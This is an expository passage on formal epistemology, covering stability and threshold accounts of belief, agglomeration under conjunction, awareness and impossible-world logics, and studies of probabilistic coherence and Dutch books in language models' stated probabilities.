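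The result depends on how finely we divide the worlds. With just two worlds, "ticket 1 wins" and "ticket 1 loses", the second is stable and the agent believes that ticket 1 will lose. Dividing the worlds the same way for ticket 2 leads the agent to believe that ticket 2 will lose. But if one set of worlds distinguishes all the tickets, the agent holds neither belief.

This can be abrupt, for example in a book of independent claims that each have probability 0.99. Each pattern of true and false claims is one world. With 68 claims, the world where all are true has a probability of about 0.505. It is stable by itself, so under the 2013 rule the agent believes the whole book. With 69 claims, that world has a probability just under one half and is no longer stable by itself.

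The smallest stable set is now "at least two of the claims are true". By the test, a stable set must include every world that is at least as probable as one of its members, so it must consist of all the patterns with at most some fixed number of errors. Each additional error makes a pattern 99 times less probable. But for any limit from 1 to 66 errors, at least 2,346 patterns have one error more than the limit, and together they outweigh any single pattern at the limit. The set becomes stable only when the limit reaches 67 errors, because few enough patterns are then left outside it.

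Adding one well-supported claim has taken the agent from believing the entire book to believing none of its individual claims. The Lockean thesis also has cut-off points, but under it the new claim would not affect the agent's belief in the other 68.

### When threshold beliefs agglomerate

Instead of restricting beliefs to stable sets, we can start with ordinary threshold beliefs and ask when they happen to join. In the three-world example, the answer changes as the threshold rises:

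| Threshold | Sets the agent believes | Do the beliefs join? |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.5, up to 0.6 | {a}, {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, b, c} | yes |
| above 0.6, up to 0.75 | {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, b, c} | no, because {a} is missing |
| above 0.75, up to 0.85 | {a, b}, {a, b, c} | yes |
| above 0.85 | {a, b, c} | yes |

A stricter threshold can therefore destroy agglomeration, and a still stricter one can restore it. Flaminio and colleagues prove that, for finitely many worlds with positive probability, threshold beliefs contain all their consequences exactly when some belief with the lowest probability among them meets a condition. Each world in that belief must be more probable than all the worlds outside it combined, which is the test for a stable set. They describe Leitgeb's condition as stronger than theirs because they take it to require stability at the belief threshold itself, so that the probability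 must remain above, say, 0.85. If the probability need only remain above one half, the two conditions agree.

A probability has a step at a world if that world is more probable than all the less probable worlds put together, and at least one world is less probable. They also show that some threshold between one half and 1 gives beliefs that join and go beyond tautologies exactly when the probability has a step. In one of their examples, four worlds have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05. There are steps at 0.6 and 0.3, and thresholds of 0.6 and 0.9 give two different sets of beliefs that join. With three worlds at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, there is no step, so the only beliefs that join are tautologies.

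This requirement is demanding. If the agent's beliefs leave n worlds open, its strongest belief must have a probability above n/(n+1). If all the other worlds together have probability d, each of the n open worlds has a probability above d. The total probability of 1 is therefore greater than (n+1) × d, so d must be less than 1/(n+1). If an agent has ruled out no combination of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, its beliefs leave at least 1,024 worlds open, and its threshold beliefs can be conjoined only if each has a probability above 0.999.

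New information can make an agent's beliefs closed under conjunction. Suppose four worlds have a probability of 0.25 each and the threshold for belief is 0.75, so the agent believes every set of three worlds but no set of two. It then comes to accept that one of the first two worlds is actual. Flaminio and colleagues propose raising the probability of a newly accepted claim only as far as the threshold, while keeping the relative probabilities of the worlds where it is true, and of those where it is false, unchanged. The first two worlds rise to 0.375 each and the other two fall to 0.125 each. The agent now believes exactly the sets that contain both of the first two worlds, so it also believes the conjunction of any of its beliefs.

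### Flipping a coin until it lands heads

Goodman and Salow object that rational beliefs need not be stable. Suppose someone will flip a fair coin until it lands heads. It seems reasonable to believe that this will take no more than seven flips, since the probability is over 0.99. But if the first six flips land tails, which is compatible with the belief, the chance that the seventh will land heads is only one half, so the belief was not stable. The same is true of "no more than n flips" for any n. On Leitgeb's theory, the agent cannot even believe that the coin will land heads within a billion flips.

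Goodman and Salow strengthen Leitgeb's theory by using one threshold for both belief and stability and keeping it fixed as evidence comes in. In this version, a coin biased towards heads doesn't remove the problem. Let h be the chance of heads on each flip. The belief that heads will come within n flips is stable only if h reaches the threshold, because the first n − 1 flips could land tails, leaving only one flip. But then "heads on the first flip" also reaches the threshold. As Kelly and Lin had in effect shown, the agent must either believe that there will be only one flip or have no opinion about the number. Leitgeb's own theory allows more for biased coins. If h is 0.6, "no more than two flips" passes his test at a threshold of one half, and the Humean thesis allows it as the agent's strongest belief. For the fair coin, the objection applies to both versions.

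In Goodman and Salow's theory, what an agent believes depends on a question. The agent ranks the possible answers by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total reaches the threshold, along with any answer tied with the last of these. It believes whatever is true on all the answers it keeps, so its beliefs agglomerate. Every belief reaches the threshold, but reaching the threshold is not sufficient for belief. For example, if worlds a, b and c have probabilities 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 and the threshold is 0.75, the agent keeps a and b. It does not believe {a, c}, although that set has a probability of 0.75, because it has not ruled out b.

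With a threshold of 0.99, the agent believes that the fair coin will land heads within seven flips. If the first flip lands tails, it believes that heads will come within the next seven, so it no longer rules out an eighth flip. Goodman and Salow regard this as the right result. An agent of this kind never gives up a belief when it learns something it already believes, but it can form new ones. For example, if it learns that heads did come within seven flips, it concludes that heads came within six.

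What the agent can believe depends on the question. Suppose it will flip a fair coin 100 times. If the question is which exact sequence of heads and tails will occur, the agent can rule nothing out, because every sequence is equally probable. If the question is how many heads there will be, it can believe that there will be no more than 90. For the same reason, it has no opinion about any ticket when the question is which ticket will win the lottery. When the question is whether ticket 1 will win, it believes that ticket 1 will lose, and it can believe the same of ticket 2 when asked about that ticket. The theory guarantees agglomeration only for beliefs that answer the same question, so the agent can hold these two beliefs without believing that both tickets will lose.

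### A logic of willingness to bet

If we accept the Lockean thesis and give up agglomeration, we still need to know which other principles hold. *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, by Jan van Eijck and Bryan Renne, answers this with two operators. Kφ means that φ has probability 1, and Bφ means that the probability of φ exceeds a fixed threshold c of at least one half.

They explain the threshold through betting. Suppose c is 3/4, and someone offers the agent a bet that costs 3 dollars and pays 4 if φ is true. Its expected gain is 4 × P(φ) − 3 dollars, which is positive exactly when P(φ) is above 3/4. The agent therefore believes φ exactly when it expects to profit from this bet. If three horses are equally likely to win and the threshold is one half, the result is the majority model.

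Every world the agent considers possible has positive probability in their models, so whatever is certain is true and K obeys S5. In their basic logic, as in the majority model, the agent believes every tautology and no contradiction. Three further axioms link belief to certainty:

- Bφ → KBφ: if the agent believes something, it is certain that it does.
- ¬Bφ → K¬Bφ: if it does not believe something, it is certain that it does not.
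- K(φ→ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ): it believes whatever it is certain follows from a belief.

Agglomeration is replaced by a weaker principle that follows from the last axiom:

(Kφ∧Bψ) → B(φ∧ψ)

An agent that is certain of φ is also certain that ψ implies φ∧ψ, so if it believes ψ, it believes φ∧ψ. It can therefore join a belief with any number of certainties, but this reasoning does not let it join two beliefs when it is certain of neither. If the backup assistant were certain that the backup runs every night and merely believed that it covers email, it would have to believe that the backup runs every night and covers email.

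Van Eijck and Renne interpret the logic with neighbourhood models. Guallart (2024), in *Modal Semantics for Reasoning with Probability and Uncertainty*, gives another reason to use such models. An agent may think the chance of rain is at least 50% without having an exact figure. Neighbourhood models can represent these lower bounds, whereas Kripke models with a probability for each world always assign an exact figure. The lower bounds Guallart studies still obey the rule for adding improbabilities, so the limits on joining claims apply to this agent too.

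### What the basic axioms leave out

Belief defined as probability above a threshold satisfies all the basic axioms, but so do some neighbourhood models that do not fit any probability. Van Eijck and Renne adapt an example from Peter Walley and Terrence Fine. Seven horses, a to g, run in a race. For each of the groups efg, abg, adf, bde, ace, cdg and bcf, the agent believes that the group contains the winner. Any two groups share a horse, so no two of these beliefs contradict each other. But every horse is in exactly three groups, so the probabilities of the seven beliefs add up to 3. At least one of them is therefore no more than 3/7, and an agent with a threshold of one half or more could not believe all seven.

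To exclude such cases, van Eijck and Renne add an axiom based on a theorem of Dana Scott. Take two lists of claims of the same length, φ₁ to φₘ and ψ₁ to ψₘ. Suppose that:

- the agent is certain that at least as many of the ψs are true as of the φs;
- it believes φ₁;
- it does not disbelieve any of the other φs.

Then it believes at least one of the ψs. At a threshold of one half, believing φ₁ means giving it a probability above one half, and not disbelieving a claim means giving it a probability of at least one half. The probabilities of the φs therefore add up to more than m/2. The probabilities of the ψs add up to at least as much, so at least one ψ must have a probability above one half.

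In the race, let the φs be the seven claims of the form "the winner is in group G", and let the ψs be their negations. Whichever horse wins, three of the φs and four of the ψs are true. By Scott's axiom, the agent must believe one of the ψs, which contradicts a belief it already has.

For a threshold of one half, the logic is complete once we add three axioms to the basic ones: Scott's axiom, axiom D, and the principle that if the agent does not disbelieve φ, it believes any claim that φ implies and that is also true at some world it considers possible where φ is false. Van Eijck and Renne credit this result to Wolfgang Lenzen, who proved a version of it in 1980.

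The argument for Scott's axiom fails at higher thresholds. With a threshold of 0.9, an agent may fail to disbelieve a claim that is only 10% likely, so the probabilities of the φs can have a small sum. Some principles that fail at a threshold of one half also hold at higher ones. With a threshold of 2/3 or more, any three beliefs are jointly consistent, so an agent that believes p and believes q never believes ¬(p∧q). In 2014 van Eijck and Renne left open which axioms give a complete logic for any threshold other than one half.

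## Whether language models' stated probabilities respect conjunction

Theories that base belief on probability assume that an agent's probabilities obey the laws of probability. A language model will give a probability for almost any claim, but it often answers each question separately, and when it does, nothing ensures that the probabilities are consistent with each other.

A set of stated probabilities is coherent if at least one probability distribution yields all of them. For a conjunction, P(p∧q) must be at most the smaller of P(p) and P(q), and at least P(p) + P(q) − 1. A logical inductor's prices satisfy the same two limits in the long run. If the backup assistant gives 0.9 to "the backup runs every night" and 0.8 to "the backup covers email", its probability for the conjunction is coherent anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8. As in the lottery, a system that believes claims whose probability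 passes a threshold can believe each claim but not their conjunction, even when its probabilities are coherent.

An agent whose probability for p∧q is above the upper limit commits the conjunction fallacy, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1983. In their best-known example, people read about Linda, who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most then judged her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. At some thresholds, such an agent believes p∧q without believing p, which violates distribution. An agent whose probability for p∧q is below the lower limit is too doubtful of the conjunction, given its probabilities for p and q.

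A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money for the bettor whatever happens. Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.9 to each of two claims, p and q, but only 0.7 to p∧q, and will buy or sell one-dollar bets at those prices. The bettor sells it bets on p and q for 90 cents each and buys a bet on p∧q for 70 cents, which leaves him with $1.10. If both claims are true, he owes two dollars and collects one. If only one is true, he owes one dollar, and if neither is true, he owes nothing. He therefore always keeps at least 10 cents.

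Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of probabilities is coherent exactly when there is no Dutch book against it. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that a set of answers that passes this test has passed every coherence test those answers allow. Checking claims two at a time is a weaker test. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to each of three claims and zero to the conjunction of any two. Each pair is coherent, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims can't add up to 1.5. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly warns that its own pairwise tests do not show that one distribution fits all of a model's probabilities.

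### The conjunction fallacy in older and newer models

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found that models' judgments often violated probability theory in ways that resemble human errors. When a model judged the same event repeatedly, its answers varied most for events of middling probability, as people's do. They linked this to the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgment in which people estimate a probability by imagining a few cases and then move the result towards one half.

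The plain conjunction fallacy now seems rare in strong models. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports no violations in English for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3, compared with 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10% for Mistral Large. The test uses only ten sets of questions per language, so a model with no recorded violations could still make occasional errors. Coherence also requires more than avoiding this fallacy, and recent models still give incoherent answers on larger sets of related questions.

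### Dutch books against stock forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated the best Dutch book against fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked about stock returns because the logical relations between these events are known in advance. Their sample has 100 stock-days, each a single stock on a single date in late 2025. Each model saw the stock's previous 60 daily returns, without the company's name, and gave the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range.

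Let z be the return divided by its recent standard deviation. Cutting z at −1, 0 and 1 gives four ranges, which combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and the certain one. The model answered each question in a separate session. A linear program then found the stakes that gave the bettor the highest guaranteed profit. The stakes could total at most one unit, because otherwise the bettor could multiply any profit by betting more.

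In one especially incoherent case, three of the answers were:

| Event | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| z is at least −1 and below 0 | 0.4000 |
| z is at least 0 and below 1 | 0.3833 |
| z is at least −1 and below 1 | 0.8167 |

The third event happens exactly when one of the first two does, so its probability should be their sum, 0.7833. The bettor buys a third of a unit on each of the first two events for 0.2611 in total and sells a third of a unit on the third for 0.2722. Whatever the return is, he collects as much on the first two bets as he owes on the third, so he keeps the difference of 0.0111. This 0.0111 also measures how far the answers are from coherence. Raising each of the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the third by the same amount makes them coherent, and no smaller adjustments would.

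The average profit ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making Mistral's answers coherent would require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points on average. For GPT-OSS-120B, a change of a fifth of a percentage point would be enough, and few decisions would depend on a difference that small. It is still far more than rounding could produce, and the profit reached 0.01 on six of the 100 stock-days.

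Coherent probabilities can be badly wrong, as when someone is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow. Among the fifteen models, the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91), but the models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Their Brier scores, the average squared error of the probabilities, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

### Adding conjunctions to the forecasts

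Andrews and Sarkar ran their further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B, which had seemed unusually coherent in early trials. In one experiment, they showed the model two stocks and asked the 14 questions about each. They then added 16 conjunctions, each the claim that stock A's return would fall in one range and stock B's in another. The conjunctions raised the average profit by 0.0024, which is more than the model's average profit in the original test.

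Extra questions can never lower the guaranteed profit, because the bettor is free to ignore them. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets of equal size, each with the four ranges for stock A and four conjunctions. In the "linked" sets, the conjunctions combined a single range for A with every range for B, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that range for A. In the "dispersed" sets, each conjunction used a different range for A and only had to be no more probable than that range. The linked sets gave 0.00097 more profit, and a similar comparison between two days for one stock gave 0.0021 more. Probabilities can fail to add up correctly even when no conjunction is more probable than its parts, so a test for the conjunction fallacy alone would miss this error.

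### Irrelevant notes and separate sessions

Irrelevant remarks had a worse effect than conjunctions. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes from the person asking, and the worst of these raised the profit about tenfold. The two largest increases came from notes by someone who felt optimistic about the stock and by someone who knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" had a significant effect.

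The gut feeling may reduce coherence so much because the note stating it accompanies every question. If a model moves both an event and its opposite from 0.50 to 0.55, each answer looks reasonable on its own, but the bettor gains 0.05. Relevant information did not reliably improve coherence either. A table of how often past returns had fallen in each range made the answers more coherent, while a news headline about the company made them less so.

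Asking all 14 questions in one query brought the profit down to roughly what rounding would produce. So the model can give coherent answers when the questions are asked together, but this would not help the backup assistant's three customers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which designs a similar test with questions about world events, treats coherence within one chat as a weaker hypothesis than coherence across separate chats. The incoherence in the stock test was mostly not random noise. Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same all five times.

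### The law of total probability

If X is true, it is true either together with z or together with "not z". Its probability is therefore the sum of the probabilities of these two conjunctions:

P(X) = P(z) × P(X|z) + P(¬z) × P(X|¬z)

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent models on this law, using cases where the model has to infer z from evidence. In one case, several newspapers report on whether a textile plant will close. Each paper is either careful or careless, and the model sees how often each paper's past reports were right. Let X be "the plant will close" and z be "the Vigoum Gazette is careful". The correct probability of z is 0.258, and the correct probability of X is 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability of X should therefore be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

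The models answered each of these questions in a separate call. Potash compared each model's direct answer for P(X) with the figure calculated from its other answers. A model can pass this test with wrong answers if they are consistent with each other.

Potash measured the gap in log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), where a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as a move from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Some questions came in three wordings, which helps distinguish answers that change with the wording from gaps that remain under all three.

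| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists across wordings | Variation with wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The columns use different kinds of average, so figures are best compared within a column. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were within about two percentage points of coherence on average. The persistent gap is statistically distinguishable from zero for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku, but the estimates come from only 83 cases and are imprecise.

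In one group of questions, X was a conjunction of several claims about invented people and companies. The gaps were largest when these questions described the reliability of the sources only in words, reaching 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini, compared with 0.16 for GPT. Overestimating conjunctions would make a model's direct answer higher than the calculated figure. On the conjunctions, Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than the calculated figures but Gemini's tended to be lower, so the models do not share a bias about them.

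In every model, larger gaps between the direct answer and the calculated figure went with larger errors, partly because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. A large gap is still a useful warning, because one can find it without knowing the right answer, but it doesn't show which estimate to trust. For every model, the calculated figure was closer to the truth than the direct answer in fewer than half of the cases. Longer reasoning did not help. GPT used about 400 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning per answer and DeepSeek about 16,900. When different wordings of the same question led a model to reason for longer, its answers were no more or less coherent.

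### A model that returns probabilities

TypeSafe's Jev is a typed-decision model, which answers a question with a probability for each option and writes no text. Software can act on these probabilities directly, so contradictions between them matter. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev on 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For instance, one sentence might entail another, contradict it or do neither. For each label, they asked separately whether it applied and whether it did not. This gave 480 pairs of probabilities, and each pair should add up to 1.

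They compared Jev with the language model Qwen3.8-27B. They obtained the model's probabilities both by asking it to write down its probability as a number and by reading off the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer.

| Source of the probabilities | Average distance of the sum from 1 |
|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written number | 0.122 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, first word | 0.293 |

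Jev's answers vary slightly when it gets the same question twice, but this variation would explain a distance of only about 0.013. Its probabilities for the three labels add up to 1.14 on average, so software should not treat them as a probability distribution. Li and colleagues checked whether Jev gave any claim a higher probability than something the claim implies, and it did so by more than 0.05 in 8.4% of checks. This was the closest they came to testing conjunctions, which they did not ask about.

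Qwen's written probabilities lean towards "yes", while its first-word probabilities favour "no" for both the claim and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. At least some of the incoherence therefore comes from how one reads the probabilities off the model, and it is unclear which set, if either, reflects what the model believes. Andrews and Sarkar likewise present coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may not match its beliefs.

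In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev on conjunctions by asking whether it was more probable that a person had a certain job, or that she had the job and belonged to an activist group. Jev chose correctly in all 500 responses to the original version of the problem, and wrongly in all 500 responses to a version they had edited. They then wrote 30 more scenarios and collected 15,000 responses, of which 54% were wrong. Jev was always right in eleven scenarios and always wrong in nine. In two others, swapping the order of the options took it from always wrong to always right.

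This shows that a perfect score on a famous problem is weak evidence of how a model will do on other versions of it, although, as Imperatrice and colleagues acknowledge, it does not prove that Jev had memorised the original. A fairly good score on negation does not guarantee success on those versions either. Jev's choices are harder to interpret than stated probabilities. Its numbers here are its probabilities that each option is the right answer, not P(p) or P(p∧q). Also, when "she has the job" appears next to "she has the job and belongs to the group", a reader may take the first to mean that she has the job but does not belong to the group. On that reading, choosing the conjunction can be correct.

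### Correcting answers after the fact

One remedy is to adjust the model's answers without changing the model. *ArbitrageForecaster*, a method from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), revises each forecast based on the model's forecasts for related questions. With OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, four rounds of correction using negations reduced the average violation for negation from 0.036 to 0.004.

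The simplest correction replaces the model's probabilities with the closest coherent set. If a model gives p a probability of 0.40 and p∧q a probability of 0.50, the closest coherent pair is 0.45 for both. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, extends an earlier proof that such a correction lowers the total squared error whatever turns out to be true. Here, the total falls from 0.41 to 0.405 if both claims are false, but the forecast for p gets worse because it rises from 0.40 to 0.45. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) notes that simple corrections may make one forecast less accurate while improving another. It proposes using the evidence and reasoning behind each forecast as well as the numbers.

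### Training with guaranteed profit as a penalty

Andrews proposes using the bettor's profit as a penalty in training. A program would generate related questions, collect the model's answers and compute the most profitable Dutch book against them, and training would adjust the model to reduce that profit. The method doesn't require the right answers, because the penalty depends only on the stated probabilities and the logical relations between the claims. Andrews reports no training results, and he stresses that a perfectly coherent model could still have terrible beliefs.

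Dragonevskiy tried a version of this on small models. One group of runs trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on questions of fact. A second group also penalised the profit from two kinds of bet, one on a claim and its negation and the other on the same claim in two question formats. Neither group trained on conjunctions. The figures are averages over four runs:

| | Before training | Facts only | Facts and penalty |
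|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on negation | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 |
| Profit on conjunction | 0.070 | 0.118 | 0.069 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 86% | 79% |

The penalty almost eliminated incoherence over negation. Stated probabilities for conjunctions were no more coherent than before training, though the penalty may have prevented the loss of coherence that training on facts alone seems to have caused.

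Half of the penalised runs failed. A model can avoid losing bets on negation by giving every claim a probability of 0.5, or by giving extreme probabilities that are consistent with each other but have little to do with the truth. Dragonevskiy observed both. Bets on conjunctions would expose the first behaviour, because the probabilities of p∧q and p∧¬q must add up to that of p, which is impossible if all three are 0.5. They would not expose the second, because a model that is certain of one complete but false description of the world still assigns coherent probabilities to every claim.

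Dragonevskiy therefore added a second penalty for giving the wrong probability to claims whose truth is known. In ten runs with a weaker profit penalty, the profit on negation fell to 0.0015 and accuracy was 85%, compared with 83% for training on facts alone. Part of the improvement on negation came from the second penalty, which by itself reduced the profit from 0.282 to 0.118.

The method was less reliable on a model with 7 billion parameters. The profit on negation fell to zero, but two of the four runs failed the stability standard Dragonevskiy had set in advance, one because its accuracy on facts collapsed. Even before training, this model showed almost no incoherence on most tests within a single question format, apparently in part because it gave nearly every claim a probability close to 0 or 1. The profit alone doesn't show whether such a model has good reason to be sure.

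## Agents that do not put their beliefs together

A neighbourhood model can represent an agent that believes p and believes q but not p∧q by leaving p∧q off the list of propositions the agent believes. This doesn't explain why the agent lacks the belief. Other models start from an explanation, such as that the agent has never considered the conjunction or that it relies on different beliefs at different times.

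The backup service can serve as a test for all of them. As before, p is "the backup runs every night" and q is "the backup covers email". Four worlds cover the possibilities:

| World | p | q | p∧q |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | true | true | true |
| w2 | true | false | false |
| w3 | false | true | false |
| w4 | false | false | false |

### Awareness

Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, introduced several logics for agents that miss consequences of their beliefs. One of them rests on the idea that an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. In the version that Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, set out, a Kripke model also lists the sentences that the agent is aware of at each world. The agent implicitly believes φ if φ is true at every accessible world. Explicit belief requires more:

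- Bφ is true at w if φ is true at every world accessible from w and the agent is aware of φ at w.

Suppose only w1 is accessible, and the agent is aware of p and of q but not of p∧q. The agent then explicitly believes p and explicitly believes q, but does not explicitly believe p∧q, so agglomeration fails. Distribution fails if the agent is aware of p∧q but not of p.

The meaning of awareness is left open. It could be familiarity with everything a sentence mentions. An agent that is aware of p and q in this sense is also aware of p∧q, so its beliefs agglomerate. Awareness could also be the ability to work out within a time limit whether a sentence is true. The agent may then run out of time before it reaches the conjunction, and the order of the parts matters too. Someone who works out 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 × 9 × 0 from left to right does a lot of multiplication that they could avoid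 by starting with the 0. Similarly, an agent might explicitly believe p∧q but not q∧p.

A hyperintensional logic can treat two logically equivalent sentences differently, which neighbourhood models can't do, and it can still keep agglomeration. In *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026) adapt Robert Stalnaker's example of William III of England, who could consider whether England could avoid a war with France but had no concept of nuclear war. Adding "and England either can or cannot avoid a nuclear war with France" to "England can avoid a war with France" gives a logically equivalent sentence, but William could grasp only the shorter one. In their logic, an agent is ignorant about any sentence whose topic it does not grasp, and the topic of a conjunction combines the topics of its parts. An agent that grasps the topics of p and q therefore grasps the topic of p∧q, so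 an agent that knows both p and q is not ignorant about p∧q.

Fagin and colleagues also consider agents that, when aware of a sentence, are aware of all its parts. Such an agent obeys axiom K, because if it believes φ and φ→ψ, it is aware of ψ and so believes ψ. It obeys distribution for the same reason. Agglomeration can still fail, because the agent can be aware of p and of q without being aware of p∧q. The proof of agglomeration from K and necessitation then fails at line 2, because an agent unaware of p∧q does not believe the tautology p→(q→(p∧q)).

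### Impossible worlds

Another approach keeps the original definition of belief but adds worlds where the laws of logic fail. Max Cresswell used such worlds in the early 1970s, and Hintikka (1975) and Veikko Rantala (1982) called them impossible worlds. The clause for belief is nearly the usual one:

- Bφ is true at w if φ is true at every world accessible from w, whether possible or impossible.

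At an impossible world, the model assigns a truth value to each sentence separately, so p and q can both be true while p∧q is false. If the only accessible worlds are w1, where p and q are both true, and an impossible world of this kind, the agent believes p and believes q but does not believe p∧q. Distribution fails if p∧q is true at every accessible world but p is false at an impossible one, because the agent then believes p∧q without believing p. Impossible worlds affect the agent's beliefs but not logical consequence, which depends only on the possible worlds, so p and q together still imply p∧q even when the agent does not believe it.

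Both principles hold again if a conjunction is true at an impossible world exactly when both its parts are. Fagin and colleagues study impossible worlds that treat "and" normally but not "not", so that p and ¬p can both be true, or neither. An agent in such a model always conjoins its beliefs, but it is not logically omniscient and can miss many of their consequences. It can fail to believe "p or not p" if it leaves open a world where neither is true. If it believes both p and p→q, it can fail to believe q, though it must believe "q, or else both p and not p".

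### Local reasoning

Fagin and Halpern's logic of local reasoning describes the agent as a society of minds, each with its own cluster of beliefs. Some physicists, for example, work with both quantum theory and general relativity while believing that the two may be incompatible. Instead of one set of accessible worlds, the model gives the agent several sets at each world, one for each frame of mind:

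- Bφ is true at w if the agent has at least one cluster at w such that φ is true at every world in that cluster.

In the table, pooled belief is what the agent would believe if it combined the information from all its frames of mind.

| Clusters | The agent believes | Pooled belief |
|---|---|---|
| {w1, w2} and {w1, w3} | p and q, with no opinion on p∧q | p∧q |
| {w1, w2}, {w1, w3} and {w2, w3, w4} | p, q and ¬(p∧q) | everything |
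| {w1, w2} and {w3, w4} | p and ¬p | everything |

In the first row, p∧q is true only at w1, and no cluster lies inside {w1}. The second row gives the backup assistant's three answers if its "no" means it disbelieves the conjunction.

The agent in the last row believes p in one frame of mind and ¬p in another, but it does not believe p∧¬p. The conjunction is true at no world, so only an empty cluster could support it, and *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning*, the full 1988 paper, allows only non-empty clusters. In a Kripke model, an agent that believed both p and ¬p would believe everything.

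Fagin and colleagues leave the exact definition of pooled belief as an exercise. The natural answer is to intersect the clusters:

- The agent's pooled beliefs at w include φ if φ is true at every world that belongs to all its clusters at w.

Pooled belief agglomerates because it again depends on a single set of worlds. It matches the operator J that Gratzl, Klein and Roy added to their logic, so it includes every sentence if the clusters have no world in common.

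Axioms M and N hold in every model of local reasoning, because each frame of mind reasons perfectly. Fagin and colleagues prove that the only other sentences that hold in every model are those that follow from M, N and ordinary logic. K fails because the agent may believe p in one frame of mind and p→q in another without ever putting them together. The agent still believes the tautology p→(q→(p∧q)), so the proof of agglomeration fails at the steps that use K. Separating the frames of mind also makes the logic easier to compute with. Deciding whether a sentence is true in some model is NP-complete, whereas for several agents with normal beliefs it is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists generally expect to be harder.

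An agent can also be wrong about how well it reasons. Fagin and colleagues call an agent narrow-minded if, in each frame of mind, it is sure that it has no other. It then believes that it is consistent, even if it believes p in one frame and ¬p in another. It also believes that if it believes p and believes q, it believes p∧q, because this is true within any one frame.

### Evidence that does not combine

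van Benthem, Fernández-Duque and Pacuit (2018), in *Evidence and plausibility in neighborhood structures*, use a clause like the one for local reasoning, but for evidence instead of belief. Each piece of evidence is a set of worlds, which need not include the actual one. The agent has evidence for φ if φ is true throughout at least one of these sets. It can therefore have evidence for p and evidence for q without having evidence for p∧q.

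Belief takes all the evidence into account. The agent collects pieces of evidence that can be true together until it can't add another without making the collection inconsistent. Van Benthem and colleagues call the resulting collection a scenario. The agent may reach different scenarios depending on which evidence it starts with.

- Bφ is true at w if, for every scenario at w, φ is true at all the worlds that belong to every piece of evidence in that scenario.

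Suppose an agent reads in one document that the backup runs every night (p) and in another that it covers email (q). The first document gives the evidence set {w1, w2}, and the second gives {w1, w3}. Both sets fit into one scenario, which leaves only w1, so the agent believes p∧q even though no single piece of evidence supports it.

A third document now says that the service never does both, which adds {w2, w3, w4}. Any two of the three documents can be right, but not all three, so there are three scenarios:

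| Scenario | World it leaves open |
|---|---|
| first and second documents | w1 |
| first and third documents | w2 |
| second and third documents | w3 |

The agent still has evidence for p, for q and for ¬(p∧q), but it no longer believes any of them. It believes only that the backup runs every night or covers email, because at least one of these is true at each of w1, w2 and w3. Belief in this model is a normal operator, so it satisfies both agglomeration and distribution. The agent keeps conflicts in its evidence out of its beliefs, but to do so it gives up beliefs that it would have kept under local reasoning.

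### Fragments and access

David Lewis described a fragmented mind in "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), using his own old beliefs about Princeton. He had thought that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs can be true together, but not all three. On his account, the beliefs belonged to separate fragments that guided him in different situations. Stalnaker developed the idea in 1984, arguing that each of an agent's actions can be rational given some coherent picture of the world, even if no single picture guides them all.

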